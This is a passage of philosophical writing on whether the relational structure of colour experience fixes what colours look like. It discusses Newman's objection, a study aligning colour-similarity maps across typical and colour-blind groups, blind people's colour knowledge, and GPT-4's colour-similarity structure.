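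Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, replied to Palmer that two different sets of qualities can't stand in the same relations, because nobody can coherently specify such a case. The second set is hard to describe without mentioning how its members are related, but this may be because we need public comparisons to teach one another words for colours. It doesn't obviously follow that there is nothing beyond those relations for the words to refer to.

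In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, Allen accepts that colours depend on one another but concludes that if I see red differently from you, I also see every other colour differently. Even then, the structure of my experience may match yours.

A structuralist can add relations that the colour map leaves out. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), another reply to Palmer, says that the nature of colour experience depends on relations outside colour space as well as inside it. Perhaps red is connected with warmth and alarm in a way that green isn't. Such connections would make it even harder for a swap to go unnoticed, but someone who believes in unfamiliar colours can suppose that those colours have the same connections.

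Ross discusses a disagreement between Austen Clark and Sydney Shoemaker about how much an account of similarity explains. Clark thinks that once psychology and neuroscience have explained why colours look similar or different to us, they have explained how colours look. Ross objects that a theory might explain the similarities without capturing the colours that are similar. Shoemaker accepts that the causal roles of experiences can explain their similarities, but denies that they can explain the individual looks, which he identifies with properties of the brain. His view avoids Ross's objection, but it leaves the superintelligence with Levine's question of why state N comes with this look and not another.

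If structuralists are right about every quality, the third premise of the structure-and-dynamics argument looks much weaker. Even with the complete map, the superintelligence would still have to find out that it was a map of experiences, but once it knew that, it would have nothing left to learn about Ruth's blue.

Structuralism could also help a superintelligence choose among bridge hypotheses. Fink and colleagues propose that brain activity can be the proper basis of a domain of experience only if it preserves that domain's structure. They illustrate this with a brain-imaging study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger, who used activity in several visual areas to tell which colour somebody was looking at. Activity in the primary visual cortex gave the most accurate predictions, but similar colours produced similar activity only in two later areas, V4 and VO1. By the structural test, the primary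 visual cortex is not the basis of colour experience.

Paßler and Doerig (2024) argue in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* that computational context matters as well as structural correspondence. One reason to agree is that a pattern of activity could have the right shape by accident, without affecting anything the brain does with colour.

### Newman's objection

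In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. If we say only that some relations with a certain structure hold among some things, we have said almost nothing except how many things there are. The problem applies equally to experience.

Suppose Ruth has five colour experiences, and a relation *R* holds between any two that look alike. We can pair each experience with a different book and say that a relation *R*′ holds between two books exactly when *R* holds between their paired experiences. The five books then have the same structure as the experiences. We could do this with any five objects, and in any of 5! = 120 ways. So if we know only that some relation with this structure holds among a set of things, all we know about them is that there are five.

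The natural reply, that *R*′ is artificial whereas *R* is a real similarity between experiences, relies on more than structure. It requires specifying which relation is meant, and "looks similar to" is a relation between experiences. Lee avoids Newman's objection in this way, because his structural facts always include the fact that they are about experiences.

Structuralists who study the brain can instead specify physical relations, such as where neurons are and when they fire. The superintelligence can find these relations in P, and unlike *R*′, they can't be made up. Structuralists then need to explain why things related in this way are experiences of colour, when a weather system whose parts stood in similar relations presumably wouldn't be. So Newman's objection doesn't refute structuralism, but it means the superintelligence needs a bridge to get from structure to experience.

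### Matching colours without their names

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested whether relations alone are enough to tell colours apart. They collected similarity judgements about 93 colours online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind. They checked for colour-blindness with a version of the standard dot-pattern test. Most of the colour-blind group probably had trouble with red and green.

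There are 4,371 possible pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and no participant judged more than 162. The researchers therefore pooled answers from 128 people to make one map and from another 128 to make a second. They removed the colour labels and had a computer match the maps using only the distances within each. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups.

The method compares distances. Let *D*ᵢⱼ be the distance between colours *i* and *j* on the first map, *D*′ₖₗ the distance between *k* and *l* on the second, and Γᵢₖ the strength with which the computer matches *i* to *k*. Apart from a smoothing term, the computer looks for the matching that minimises

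Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

added up over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. The total is small if colours that are far apart on one map have partners that are equally far apart on the other. It would be hopeless to try every one-to-one matching, since there are more than 10¹⁴⁴, so the program searched from 200 starting points and kept the best result.

The researchers then put the labels back and counted how often a colour's own counterpart was its strongest match, or among its three or five strongest.

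| Groups compared | Strongest match | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The last comparison failed even though the two kinds of map were similar overall. In one example, the distances on a typical map and a colour-blind map had a correlation of 0.66. The matching probably failed because reds and greens lie close together on the colour-blind map and far apart on the typical one.

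These results are good evidence that the map of human colour judgements is lopsided enough to identify most colours at least roughly. If the map were a perfect sphere, the right matching would have fit no better than one that turned the map upside down. But some of the lopsidedness may come from the researchers' choice of 93 colours, since an uneven sample of a symmetrical space would also look lopsided.

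The results don't show that any two individuals have the same structure. Each map was an average, and two groups with the same mixture of different people would produce matching averages. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person, all of which the superintelligence could calculate.

They conjecture that people whose structures don't match must have different experiences, but they don't think a match is enough to show that two people's experiences are the same. They also warn that the judgements might partly reflect what people know about colours, not only how colours look. *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children* (2025) describes a task that might reduce this problem, in which children rate pairs of colours using simple pictures instead of verbal descriptions.

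### Learning the map from other people

People who have never seen colours can learn a good deal about how colours relate to one another. In 1978, the psychologist Gloria Marmor asked students who had been blind from early life to judge how similar named colours were, and their answers roughly reproduced the colour circle. They had presumably learned from conversation and reading that orange, for example, is close to red.

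Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2021 that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But the two groups reasoned about colour similarly. Both thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Both groups also judged imaginary objects similarly, so the blind participants weren't just repeating facts they had heard.

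Neither result shows that the blind participants knew what yellow looks like. A person can work out that stop signs need a consistent colour by thinking about what the signs are for. But on Lee's account, the structure of colour experience is part of what it is like, so the participants may have known that part without knowing the rest.

The language model GPT-4 has also learned the structure of colour similarities that most people share, including details that colour-blind people's judgements lack. In an earlier study by Kawakita's group, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), the computer could match GPT-4's colour judgements with those of people with typical colour vision. When it tried to match them with those of colour-blind people, it paired only 1.08% of colours correctly, which is about chance.

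Kawakita and colleagues cite this as a reason for caution about their own method. They don't think the match shows that language models have colour experiences. If a system with no experiences could produce the same map as Ruth, we can't infer from the map that she has them.

Other questions about colour may be harder to answer from text. *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue* (Savchuk, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people and a text-only model what colour the number three, anger and the made-up word "gricker" are. The report suggests that reasoning about colour may depend on direct perception as well as language. But a model that gave exactly the same answers as people would have learned which colours people associate with which words, and could still lack any experience of colour.

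The blind participants and the models learned from people who see. The blind participants also had experiences of their own, so they could assume that their friends were describing experiences. The superintelligence has the same sentences in P but, as with the smell of ammonia, it can't make that assumption. If it had only the physics of light and a planet where nobody had evolved eyes, it would have no one to copy the map from. It would have to work out which creatures could see colours and how those creatures would compare them, but for an ideal reasoner that would only be a longer calculation. Mary could have drawn the finished map in her black-and-white room, with every distance correct, and still have wondered what experience belonged at the point marked "red".
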